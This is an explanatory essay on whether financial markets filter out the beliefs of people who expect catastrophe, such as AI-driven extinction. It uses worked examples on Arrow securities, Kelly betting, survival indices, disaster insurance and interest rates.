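# Do markets filter out the beliefs of people who expect catastrophe?

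## How could a belief drop out of market prices?

A market price depends on what traders expect and how much money each of them puts behind that expectation. A pension fund that thinks a company will fail moves the company's share price far more than a student who thinks the same. Since at least the 1960s, economists have argued for what is called the market selection hypothesis, which says that traders with accurate beliefs make money and traders with inaccurate ones lose money, so prices move toward the accurate traders' views over time. If the hypothesis is true, people can estimate how likely an event is from the price of an asset that depends on it.

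Some people expect human extinction within decades or sooner, and they now often give AI as the reason. Others expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, either through very fast growth or by causing extinction. According to the strongest version of the filtering argument, market prices reflect almost none of what these people believe. They have little reason to save, so they spend their wealth or never build any. They also have little reason to bet on what they expect, since they would be dead or too rich to care by the time the bet paid off. As their money leaves the market, prices come to reflect the beliefs of people who expect neither outcome. If this is right, a calm bond market is no evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

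### Two people and a flood

The simplest asset for showing how beliefs affect prices is the Arrow security, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. It pays one dollar if a given event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only traders in an economy with two such securities. One pays if the river floods this year, and the other pays if it stays dry. Ann puts the chance of a flood at 10%, and Ben puts it at 60%. Ann has $600 to invest, and Ben has $400.

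How traders divide their money between securities depends on their attitude to risk. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) work an example in which every trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Suppose a trader with W dollars thinks a flood has probability p, and puts x dollars on the security that pays if there is a flood and the rest on the one that pays if there isn't. The trader chooses x to maximize p·log(x) + (1 − p)·log(W − x). Prices only add a constant to this, so they don't affect the choice. The answer is x = pW, so the trader stakes on each event a share of their money equal to the probability they give it.

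| | Chance of flood | Invests | On flood | On dry | Wealth after a flood | Wealth after a dry year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | $600 | $60 | $540 | $200 | $771 |
| Ben | 60% | $400 | $240 | $160 | $800 | $229 |
| Total | | $1,000 | $300 | $700 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever event happens, the holders of the matching security collect the full $1,000. So there must be 1,000 flood securities, each paying $1, and Ann and Ben paid $300 for them, or 30 cents each. This price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth share, each person's fraction of all wealth: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. Gamblers call Ann and Ben's staking strategy the Kelly rule. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock) derives the same average for prediction markets, where people bet on events directly.

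The price equals the wealth-weighted average belief in this example because traders have logarithmic utility and the economy is equally rich with or without the flood. Real floods destroy things, and a dollar matters more to people who have just lost a house. They would therefore pay more than 30 cents for the flood security, and its price would overstate the average belief. This correction is large for catastrophes. The wealth-weighted average is a crude way to think about asset prices, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote in a January 2023 forum post on AI and interest rates, but it is good enough to show where a belief could drop out of prices.

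### How a price comes to be right

Blume and Easley distinguish three ways a market can predict well, one of which is averaging. If the true chance of a flood is 30%, the price is exactly right even though Ann and Ben are both badly wrong, because one overestimates the chance, the other underestimates it, and their wealth happens to be split so that the errors cancel.

Selection can also remove a belief from prices, by moving wealth away from the people who hold it. After a flood Ben holds 80% of the money, and next year's price rises to 50 cents. After a dry year his share falls to 23%, and the price drops to about 21 cents. Blume and Easley point out that these shifts follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. An observer who began with 60% confidence in Ann's view of the river and 40% in Ben's would have 20% and 80% after one flood, the same as the wealth shares.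 Economists often credit the selection argument to Milton Friedman. Blume and Easley say this is wrong, and trace its application to asset markets to Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner in the mid-1960s. Cootner wrote that traders who forecast better than average "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight".

Traders can also learn from prices. Ann sees the flood security at 30 cents, wonders what other traders have noticed about the river, and raises her estimate of the chance of a flood from 10% to 20%. This doesn't require any wealth to change hands, although someone must already have traded on the information.

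Beliefs about extinction might not reach prices through any of these mechanisms. Averaging only counts money that is in the market. Selection moves wealth to Ben in the years when the river floods, but correctly predicting human extinction would not make anyone richer afterward. And if Ben never trades on his belief, Ann cannot learn about it from his trades.

People often confuse selection with market efficiency, the idea that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat them. Efficiency is about prices at a given moment, while selection is about who ends up with the money. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the subject, describes the older argument that markets favour rational investors and that assets therefore eventually carry efficient prices.

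Selection can also make a price less accurate. Suppose again that the true chance of a flood is 30%, and that the market in the example happens to start at the right price. By the measure of distance that determines who survives in these models, Ann's 10% is slightly closer to 30% than Ben's 60% is, so over many years Ann collects nearly all the wealth and the price settles at 10 cents. Selection favors the most accurate trader present, even if that trader is not very accurate. The economist Armen Alchian made this point about firms in 1950, comparing competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

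In the standard models, which traders last in the market depends on a survival index that combines accuracy with patience, so a patient trader with poor beliefs can outlast an impatient one with good beliefs. For most financial purposes, someone who expects extinction behaves like a very impatient person.

### Impatience, growth and the interest rate

Ann and Ben can trade directly on a flood, but investors have no comparable market in extinction, so economists interested in AI have looked at the real interest rate instead. This is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a loan charges 5% in a year when people expect prices to rise 3%, its real rate is about 2%. For horizons of ten years or more, researchers can read the real rate from inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with the price level and which the United States has issued since 1997.

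The usual starting point is a formula called the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, write as

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of people's consumption, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing. Economists often express impatience as a discount factor, the weight below one that a person gives next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a ρ of about 1%. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending over time. Someone with a low σ wants steady spending from year to year and will demand a lot of interest to spend less now and more later.

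With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the rule gives a real rate of 2%, not far from what rich countries have now. If growth rose to 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI that goes well, the real rate would be 31%. The result depends heavily on σ, which they note economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With 30% growth, the rate would be 16% if σ were 2 and 61% if it were 0.5, both far above current rates.

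A risk of extinction raises ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Someone who would ordinarily lend $100 for a year at 2% will want about 7% if they see a 5% chance that everyone will be dead before repayment, because the money would then be worthless to them. People who expect to be rich next year also want a higher rate, because an extra $100 will matter less to them then than it does now. In both cases people would rather spend than lend, so borrowers compete for less money and the interest rate rises. Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates at the end of 2022 that investors were not expecting transformative AI for decades.

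A worried person who stops saving does affect a price, because their money is no longer available to borrowers, but the effect is small. If people who expect a 5% annual chance of extinction hold 2% of all wealth, and nobody else is worried, then in a simple model where traders have logarithmic utility, the real interest rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. That is too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements, and the effect shrinks further as the worried people spend their wealth.

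The rule also has limits that matter for AI in particular. It assumes people know what growth will be, but uncertainty makes them save as a precaution, which lowers rates. The threat of a disaster that leaves survivors also lowers rates, because savings are most valuable to people who have lost everything else. The link between growth and rates is also more complicated if the gains go to a few people. The economist Caleb Maresca describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

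Someone who expects a transformation may have reason to keep saving. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that automation will redirect wages to whoever controls the AI systems, and that richer households will control more of them. This gives households a reason to build up wealth beforehand. Interest rates before the transformation still rise substantially in the model, so the paper weakens the claim about saving more than the claim about rates.

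### Depletion, abstention and non-payment

The strong claim contains three mechanisms, and the flood example can separate them.

Depletion happens when people with a belief spend their wealth or fail to build it up. If Ben spends $300 of the $400 to enjoy life before investing, the price of the flood security falls from 30 cents to about 17, though Ben is as worried as before. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports what looks like a real instance. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He has paid nothing into a retirement account for about ten years and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. He still has the old account, though, and not contributing to a pension doesn't go as far as running down one's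 wealth.

Other people with similar worries do the opposite. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many take AI risk seriously, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Two early replies both leaned toward saving. One commenter argued that if AI threatens to create a permanent underclass, people should try to stay out of it. The other argued that somebody 80% sure of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance of surviving. Two comments are too few to generalize from, but they show that we need evidence before assuming that people who expect catastrophe stop saving.

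A belief can drop out of prices through abstention, when the person who holds it has money but doesn't trade on it. An office worker may be certain that a friend's startup will fail, but the company is private and there is no practical way to bet against it. The worker's savings stay in the bank, and the startup's valuation reflects the investors who like it. Abstention can also be partial. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that people who stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends act as if they had moved their beliefs toward the market price. If Ben stakes half the recommended amount, the flood security costs 22.5 cents. If he stays out altogether, it costs 10 cents, which reflects Ann's belief alone.

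Non-payment can remove a belief from prices without anyone leaving the market. If a passenger on an ocean liner offers another passenger a bet that the ship will sink and kill everyone aboard, nobody could collect on it, so winning is worth nothing, however likely the sinking. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) makes the same point about asset prices, since investors presumably put no value on payouts after human extinction, and perhaps none on payouts in a world so rich that everyone can consume without limit. A security that paid out only if a flood drowned both Ann and Ben would sell for zero, even if Ann came to share Ben's 60% estimate.

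Such a belief can still lower the price of everything that pays out later, which means higher interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi show that it cannot change the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date. Extinction before 2040 would wipe out both a 2040 bond and a 2040 claim on AI profits, so comparing their prices doesn't reveal how likely investors think extinction is.

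These mechanisms need different kinds of evidence. Depletion is a claim about household saving, so surveys or account records could refute it. Testing abstention requires looking at what worried people hold and trade, and why. If people afraid of AI turned out to save as much as their neighbours, that would refute depletion but not abstention, because their savings could be in an index fund that doesn't move any price in the direction of their fears. Non-payment requires hardly any data on behaviour because it follows almost entirely from the nature of the event, but it covers only extinction and extreme abundance. After a pandemic or war that killed a tenth of the population, plenty of people would be left to collect, and an asset that paid out then could be extremely valuable.

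## Do markets reward accurate beliefs?

Economists first applied the argument that competition weeds out bad judgment to firms, not investors. Around 1950 they were debating whether managers maximize profits, as textbooks assumed, given that most managers lack the information to work out how. In response, Alchian compared competition to a race, in which results matter more than intentions. In the best-known version of the argument, published in 1953, Milton Friedman wrote that a firm that happens to behave like a profit maximizer will "acquire resources with which to expand", while a firm that doesn't will shrink. Economists could therefore assume that firms maximize profits without believing that managers calculate how to do it.

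Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason to assume that firms maximize profits, theorists should model the selection itself. Later models gave mixed results. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) cites a 1999 paper by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximize their expected dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other strategies have some chance of lasting forever. After long enough, practically none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers.

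Friedman also argued that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money. Eugene Fama applied similar reasoning to the stock market in 1965. If enough sophisticated traders notice that a share has risen above its intrinsic value, they will sell and prevent a bubble. These arguments, together with Cootner's point that good forecasters accumulate wealth, became the selection argument for asset prices. None of these economists proved it. Blume and Easley say that people long believed the argument "without any apparent justification".

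### The noise trader challenge

Economists use the term noise traders for people who trade on worthless information as if it were useful. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, built a model in which noise traders can earn more than investors who understand the market. Its two assets pay the same certain dividend. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for goods at a fixed price. The other asset is in limited supply, so it is worth whatever the next buyers will pay. Everyone lives for two periods, buying assets when young and selling them when old. Noise traders misjudge the second asset's future price by a random amount, so nobody knows what the next generation of them will pay.

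This makes the second asset risky even though its dividend is certain. Sophisticated investors can see when it is too cheap, but they have to sell one period later whether or not the price has recovered, so they buy only a little. Noise traders who are moderately too optimistic buy more, and they earn a higher average return for bearing a risk that they create. Noise traders whose average belief is pessimistic hold less of the risky asset than sophisticated investors and never earn more than them. Extreme optimists also earn less than sophisticated investors, because they bid the price up too far.

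This was a good reply to Friedman's claim about speculators, but it didn't show that noise traders survive in the long run. The model's investors live for only two periods and the proportion of noise traders never changes, so no one's wealth can build up or run out over time. De Long and colleagues warned readers not to "overinterpret our result", since noise traders' more variable returns might leave nearly all of them poor and a few very rich.

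*Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume 2011), a set of lectures, uses a gamble to show how far apart average wealth and likely wealth can be. Each day for 50 days, a player can bet any share of their money, with a two-thirds chance of doubling the stake and a one-third chance of losing it. Betting everything every day maximizes expected final wealth, which is about 1.8 million times the starting amount. But a single loss leaves the player with nothing, and the chance of winning all 50 bets is less than two in a billion. A player who follows the Kelly rule bets a third of their money each day and typically turns $1 into about $17.

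In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues model noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are, take too much risk, and have no effect on prices. In the model, these traders as a group come to hold a high share of all wealth with probability close to one.

Blume and Easley object that because prices are set outside the model, the noise traders and the rational investors never win money from each other. They also reject the way the calculation handles luck. In an infinite crowd of gamblers who bet everything each day, some are always still winning, and the crowd's total wealth grows by a third a day forever. In a crowd of a million, there is about an even chance that all of them are broke by day 35. In a similar case that Blume and Easley worked out with coin flips, the noise traders' share of wealth eventually shrinks to nothing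 for any finite number of traders. It grows only if the number of traders is taken to infinity before time is. Their version leaves out a shock that hits all investors at once in the 1991 model, so it answers the argument from luck without reproducing the whole model.

### A hundred wet and dry years

To see what happens when traders do take each other's money, suppose the flood example repeats every year. Each year has a 60% chance of being wet, independent of other years, and is otherwise dry. Cora correctly puts the chance of a wet year at 60%, Dan puts it at 50%, and neither ever changes their mind. They start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility, and are equally patient. This is Blume and Easley's standard two-state economy with numbers filled in.

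Suppose Cora and Dan each have $100 to invest after this year's spending. Cora stakes $60 on wet and $40 on dry, and Dan stakes $50 on each. A security that pays $1 in a wet year then costs 55 cents, the average of their beliefs. If the year is wet, Cora collects $109 and Dan $91. If it's dry, Cora collects $89 and Dan $111.

Both traders pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of their wealth. A wet year multiplies Cora's wealth relative to Dan's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry year multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 years, 60 of them wet, the ratio has grown to 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, and Cora's share of wealth has gone from 50% to about 88%.

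| Wet years out of 100 | Cora's share of wealth | Price of the wet security |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 51 cents |
| 55 | 50% | 55 cents |
| 60 | 88% | 59 cents |
| 65 | 98% | 60 cents |
| 70 | 99.8% | 60 cents |

Luck matters a lot even over a century. There is about an 18% chance of 55 or fewer wet years, in which case Dan is ahead despite being wrong.

As with Ann and Ben, these shifts match Bayes' rule. If an observer began by considering 60% and 50% equally likely, their confidence in 60% would always equal Cora's share of the wealth, and their forecast for next year would equal the market price. Blume and Easley call the market a Bayesian learner in this sense, since its price improves even though neither trader learns anything.

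Cora's typical yearly advantage comes from averaging the logarithms of the two factors, using the true chances:

0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020

This quantity is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to Dan's belief. It is the sum over possible events of p × log(p/b), where p is an event's true probability and b is the probability the trader gives it. It is zero when the trader is exactly right and positive otherwise. In this example, it means Cora's wealth typically grows about 2% a year faster than Dan's. In the earlier flood example, where the true chance was 30%, Ann's belief of 10% had a relative entropy of 0.154, lower than the 0.184 for Ben's belief of 60%, so Ann eventually got the money.

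Her victory also distorted the price, which had started out exactly right because the two traders' errors cancelled. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the model by letting some traders base their beliefs partly on the market's consensus. Under certain conditions, the long-run price still benefits from averaging opposite errors.

### From one example to a theorem

Cora and Dan both have logarithmic utility, and Blume and Easley (1992) showed that this matters. They described traders by the fraction of wealth they save and how they divide it between securities, whatever their reasons. If everyone saves the same fraction, a trader who stakes money in proportion to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. But a trader can know the true probabilities and stake money differently. Suppose someone knows that 60% of years are wet but enjoys risk, and stakes 75% of their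 savings on wet. The relative entropy of the truth with respect to their stakes is 0.054, against 0.020 for Dan's, so Dan's wealth grows faster. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) summarized the finding by saying that markets need not drive out people who predict badly if nobody follows the winning rule.

Sandroni changed the result by letting traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are driven out. The proof assumes that all wealth consists of claims on the output of productive assets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then generalized the result to any Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. This covers every competitive market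 that is complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. In this literature, a trader survives if their consumption share, their fraction of all current spending, doesn't go to zero in the long run, and vanishes if it does. These terms describe only consumption, since everybody in these models lives forever.

The proof compares what an extra dollar is worth to two traders, i and j. In a complete market, each buys claims on future spending until an extra dollar's worth of any claim adds the same amount to expected wellbeing. The benefit of a little more spending t years from now, after a particular history of wet and dry years, has three parts. These are the trader's discount factor β raised to the power t, the probability P that the trader gives to that history, and the marginal utility u′, which is how much a little more spending would add to their wellbeing at that point.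 Both traders face the same price for the claim, so it cancels when we divide one trader's condition by the other's:

u′ᵢ / u′ⱼ = constant × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × (Pⱼ/Pᵢ)

Take logarithms and divide by t. The constant fades away as t grows. The law of large numbers ensures that the frequency of wet years approaches the true one, so the probability term becomes a difference between relative entropies. In the long run,

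(1/t) × log(u′ᵢ / u′ⱼ) → (log βⱼ − Iⱼ) − (log βᵢ − Iᵢ)

where I is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to each trader's beliefs. The survival index is the quantity in each pair of brackets:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy

If j has the higher index, the ratio on the left grows without limit. Trader j can't spend more than the whole economy produces, so j's marginal utility can't fall to zero. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if i's spending goes to zero. The spending of every trader whose index is below the highest in the market goes to zero in the same way.

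Attitudes to risk don't affect which trader vanishes, although they do affect how quickly marginal utility rises as spending falls, and so the path of a trader's spending. This is surprising because the risk lover who staked 75% lost to Dan in the 1992 version. Here, though, traders also adjust their saving, and a trader who chooses both bets and saving optimally satisfies the condition above whatever their attitude to risk.

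### Patience can beat accuracy

Suppose now that Cora has a discount factor of 0.94 and Dan has one of 0.96.

| | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.94 | −0.0619 | 0 | −0.0619 |
| Dan | 0.96 | −0.0408 | 0.0201 | −0.0610 |

Dan's index is higher, so Cora's share of wealth shrinks toward zero. With logarithmic utility, people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to one minus the discount factor, so Cora spends 6% and Dan 4%. Dan's extra saving makes his wealth grow about 2.1% a year faster relative to Cora's, slightly more than the 2.0% he loses by being wrong. In the long run the wet security costs 50 cents, though it is worth 60, as Cora believed.

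Dan's advantage here is so small that luck would hide it for tens of thousands of years. If he were slightly more patient, with a discount factor of 0.97, he would typically hold about three quarters of the wealth after a century. A discount factor of about 0.959 would just offset his error, so anyone whose beliefs are as wrong as Dan's needs a discount factor roughly two percentage points higher to beat someone with accurate beliefs.

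Wealth shares and consumption shares can differ. In this example, when Cora and Dan have equal wealth, she accounts for 60% of current spending and he accounts for 40%. Security prices depend on what people invest, and Dan invests slightly more than Cora, so a survey of spending would overstate how much her beliefs affect prices.

Someone with an ordinary discount factor of 0.96 who believes there is a 2% chance of human extinction each year has an effective discount factor of about 0.94, the same as Cora's. This is how the theory applies to people who expect catastrophe.

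The sign of the survival index differs between papers. Hongjun Yan, who studied the same question in growing economies, defines the index with the opposite sign, so the trader with the lowest value survives. The 2006 draft of *The Market Organism* also has a misprint in its first corollary, where prices converge to the beliefs of the trader with the "minimal" index. The word should be "maximal", as it is in the explanation beneath the corollary and in the 2008 survey.

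Having the highest index is necessary for survival but not always sufficient, because traders can tie. A trader who thinks 69.5% of years are wet is almost exactly as wrong as Dan by relative entropy. If the two are equally patient, neither drives the other out, and the price wanders between 50 and 69.5 cents forever, repeatedly coming very close to each end. A third trader who knows the truth but is just impatient enough to tie with them will hold a noticeable share of consumption only for a vanishing fraction of the time. When there are more than three possible events, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' in this way vanishes altogether. Blume concludes in his lectures that survival in these cases requires "much patience and extreme beliefs".

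### Traders who learn

Real investors learn, and the 2006 theorem covers traders who update by Bayes' rule. Under the theorem, a trader who knows less at the start can see their share of wealth shrink toward zero, even if they eventually learn the truth. Suppose Eli starts with no opinion about the weather, treats every chance of a wet year from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updates each year. If Eli and Cora start with equal wealth and are equally patient, then after 100 years with 60 wet ones Cora has about eight times Eli's wealth. After 1,000 years she has about 26 times as much. Eli's estimate is by then very close to 60%, but he lost wealth to Cora while learning what she knew from the start, and the gap keeps growing slowly. A trader with more unknown quantities to estimate falls behind faster.

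*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) puts this in terms that computer scientists use for trading algorithms. An algorithm's regret is how far the growth of its wealth, measured in logarithms, has fallen short of the growth from the best fixed split of money chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per period shrinks toward zero whatever happens. The paper shows that at every date, not just in the long run, the logarithm of the ratio of two traders' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. In the century with 60 wet years, Cora's regret is zero and Dan's is 2.01, which is the logarithm of 7.5.

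A no-regret algorithm can therefore still go broke. A Bayesian trader who considers a finite list of possibilities that includes the truth has expected regret that never exceeds a fixed amount. For example, if a trader starts out thinking 50% and 60% are equally likely, their wealth is the average of what Cora's and Dan's strategies would have earned them, so it never falls below half of what Cora's would have earned. If an algorithm's regret grows without limit, however slowly, its share of the wealth shrinks toward zero when it trades against such a Bayesian trader.

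The Bayesian's advantage disappears if the truth isn't among the possibilities they consider. They settle on the closest wrong answer and lose ground at a steady rate, as Dan does, so any no-regret algorithm eventually overtakes them. Eli overtakes Dan after a little over a century. Easley and colleagues simulated a case where the true chance was 70% and a Bayesian considered only 30%, 80% and 90%. For the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the million-round run, a no-regret learner with the truth among its options held almost all the wealth almost all the time. Easley and colleagues also found that tiny random errors in updating, which average out to zero, stop a Bayesian's beliefs from ever settling, even when the truth is among the possibilities considered.

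To protect traders from this, Easley and colleagues propose a Bayesian rule that never lets any possibility's weight fall too close to zero, and another that switches to a no-regret algorithm if the Bayesian rule falls too far behind. These would help in a market with thousands of similar rounds. Forecasts of something that has never happened are harder to protect, because nobody knows whether the list of possibilities includes the truth, and there are few rounds in which to find out.

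### What the theorems assume

The results depend on people being able to trade on every event, which lets Cora profit from each of Dan's mistakes. When some events can't be traded on, someone with wrong beliefs can win, as Blume and Easley showed with examples in 2006.

The economy's total output must also stay within fixed limits. The upper limit keeps trader j's marginal utility from falling to zero in the proof. If output grows fast enough, attitudes to risk matter again and a trader with a lower index can win. The lower limit ensures that there is always something to consume. This rules out human extinction, so the theorem doesn't directly show who would be rewarded for expecting extinction.

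Finally, each trader must give some positive probability to everything that can happen. A trader who is certain a flood is impossible will stake nothing on it and lose all their wealth the first time the river floods. Their relative entropy is infinite, so patience cannot make up for it. Blume and Easley say they impose this condition for convenience, since a trader who broke it would not survive anyway.

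## When do pessimists keep or gain wealth?

In the survival theorems, inaccurate beliefs put traders at a disadvantage, whether the beliefs are too gloomy or too cheerful. If everyone is equally patient, then to keep or gain wealth a pessimist only has to be closer to the truth than the optimists they trade with. In markets where nobody can bet on the bad event, a pessimist can be badly wrong and still end up rich, because fear makes people save.

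### Insurance against a disaster with survivors

*Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Chen, Joslin and Tran, 2010) models an economy in which a disaster occasionally cuts total spending by 40%. Pessimists expect a disaster about every 60 years, a chance of 1.7% a year, which is the economist Robert Barro's estimate from the twentieth-century history of many countries. Optimists expect one every 1,000 years. Markets are complete, so the two groups can trade insurance that pays $1 if a disaster strikes.

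Everyone in the model has a relative risk aversion of 4, so when a person's spending falls by 1%, an extra dollar becomes about 4% more valuable to them. After a 40% fall, an extra dollar is worth (1/0.6)⁴, or 7.7 times as much. Pessimists put the chance of a payout at 1.7%, so those with no insurance will pay up to 13 cents for $1 of cover (1.7% × 7.7). Optimists put the chance at 0.1%, so at that price they expect to make almost 13 cents on each $1 of cover they sell. When optimists are few, they sell cover worth up to 40% of their wealth, and a disaster would cut their spending by 70%.

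Pessimists lose their insurance premiums in quiet years and collect when a disaster happens. The size of these gains and losses follows from the condition used in the survival proof, that the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities tracks the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. With a relative risk aversion of 4, pessimists' spending relative to optimists' falls by about 0.4% in each quiet year and doubles in a disaster, so one disaster makes up for about 177 quiet years. If disasters come more often than once in 177 years, the pessimists win in the long run, even if they overestimate the danger almost threefold.

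Long-run effects on wealth can take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues calculated how wealth would change over 50 years, and the table restates their results as the pessimists' share of wealth.

| Pessimists' share at the start | No disaster | One disaster | Two disasters | Three disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 16% | 28% | 47% |
| 50% | 44% | 65% | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 88% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
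| Chance, if pessimists are right | 43% | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Chance, if optimists are right | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

(The last two rows are swapped by mistake in the 2010 draft.) Even if the pessimists are right, the most likely number of disasters in 50 years is zero, and in that case they lose wealth. Anyone who judged the two groups by their returns over those 50 years would wrongly conclude that the other group was right.

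Evidence also takes a long time to settle the disagreement. If the chance of a disaster is 3% a year, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in a century, so a hundred years without one would barely be enough to reject a 3% estimate at the usual 5% significance level.

### How few optimists it takes

The price of disaster insurance depends heavily on how much of the wealth optimists own. Chen and colleagues measure the effect through the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. The premium is 4.7% if pessimists own all the wealth, 2.7% if optimists own 10% of it, and 1.7% if optimists own 20%.

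The premium falls this fast because the insurance protects pessimists from the worst losses, which they will pay the most to avoid. When optimists hold 20% of the wealth, a disaster cuts the pessimists' spending by about 30% instead of 40%. An extra dollar is then worth 4.2 times as much to them after a disaster as before, and the price of $1 of cover drops by nearly half, from 13 cents to about 7. The wealth-weighted average estimate of the annual chance of disaster falls only from 1.7% to 1.4%. An economist who saw the 7-cent price and assumed that everyone held the same belief would infer a disaster about once every 108 years, though the owners of 80% of the wealth expect one every 60.

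Making the pessimists more pessimistic raises the premium only while optimists own little of the wealth. If pessimists put the chance of a disaster at 2.5% a year, the premium is 6.8% when they own everything, 4.1% when optimists own 2% of the wealth, and below 1% once optimists own more than 8.5%. The premium is then lower than it would have been with milder pessimists, because wider disagreement leads to more trade.

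The premium can be low even when nobody is an optimist. Chen and colleagues give an example where one group fears rare disasters that cut spending by 40% and the other fears more frequent ones that cut it by 30%. Either group alone would produce a premium of 4.6%. When both are present, they insure each other, since each thinks the other's disaster unlikely, and the premium is below 2% whenever the second group owns between 9% and 99% of the wealth. In a more realistic version, one group bases its beliefs on disasters in 35 countries and the other only on those in the United States. The premium falls from 4.4% to 2.0% when the second group owns 10% of the wealth.

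A small premium is therefore weak evidence that investors are calm, since it may only mean that someone is willing to sell insurance. Chen and colleagues describe disaster risk as "latent" in the 2012 published version of their paper. When a disaster strikes, the optimists lose much of their wealth and can't sell as much insurance, so the premium jumps.

The model probably overstates how much insurance real markets would supply. The sellers' wealth consists of claims on future income, and in practice buyers would want collateral. A seller whose spending would fall by 70% in a disaster might have trouble convincing buyers that they would pay.

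Datta and Sethi (2023), in *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth*, model a lending market in which traders hold either risky bonds or cash. When borrowers repay, wealth moves to the optimists, who hold the bonds, and borrowing grows. When many borrowers default, wealth moves to the pessimists, who hold cash.

### When the only asset is a safe bond

If disaster insurance doesn't exist, pessimists can't waste money on it. *Market Prices of Risk with Diverse Beliefs, Learning, and Catastrophes* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov) compares two economies with the same people and beliefs but different markets. Total income grows 3% in a good year, shrinks 1% in a mild recession, and shrinks 10% in a deep one. Two groups each receive half the income. The informed group knows that one recession year in ten is deep. The pessimists start out thinking that half of recession years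 are deep, and update by Bayes' rule as recessions happen.

In the first economy, people can trade Arrow securities on every outcome. The informed group sells the pessimists an overpriced security that pays in a deep recession. Deep recessions come less often than the pessimists expect, so on average the informed group grows rich. This is the usual result, and it matches the survival theorem.

In the second economy, the only asset is a one-year bond that always repays. Wealth now moves the other way, and a recession year in which each group spends its own income helps show why. Both groups think there is a 50% chance that next year will be good. The informed group gives a deep recession a 5% chance, and the pessimists give it 25%. Relative risk aversion is 2 and people discount the future by 4% a year, so each group values a safe dollar next year at its expected value of 1/(income growth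 factor)², divided by 1.04. That expected value is 0.992 for the informed group and 1.035 for the pessimists. The pessimists would therefore neither borrow nor lend at an interest rate of about 0.5%, and the informed group would do neither at about 4.8%.

At any interest rate between these two, the pessimists want to lend and the informed group wants to borrow. The pessimists overestimate the risk of a deep recession and are saving for one, and a bond is the only asset they can buy that pays when it comes. To the informed group, the loan looks cheap. The gap is smaller in good years, but the pessimists' rate is still lower, at about 8.6% against 9.4%, so they keep lending.

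In this economy, the pessimists overestimate the risk of disaster and save in bonds, which pay them interest. If they bought disaster insurance instead, they would lose the premium when no disaster came, whereas a bond is repaid either way. The informed group knows the true odds but can't profit from them by selling insurance. It goes further into debt until, around year 80 of the simulations, it reaches the borrowing limit, which Cogley and colleagues set at two years' income.

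Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, show that neither group vanishes in the long run when a bond is the only asset traded. The debtors still receive their income every year. At an interest rate of 5%, debtors who owed two years' income would pay a tenth of each year's income in interest, so they end up poorer but not destitute.

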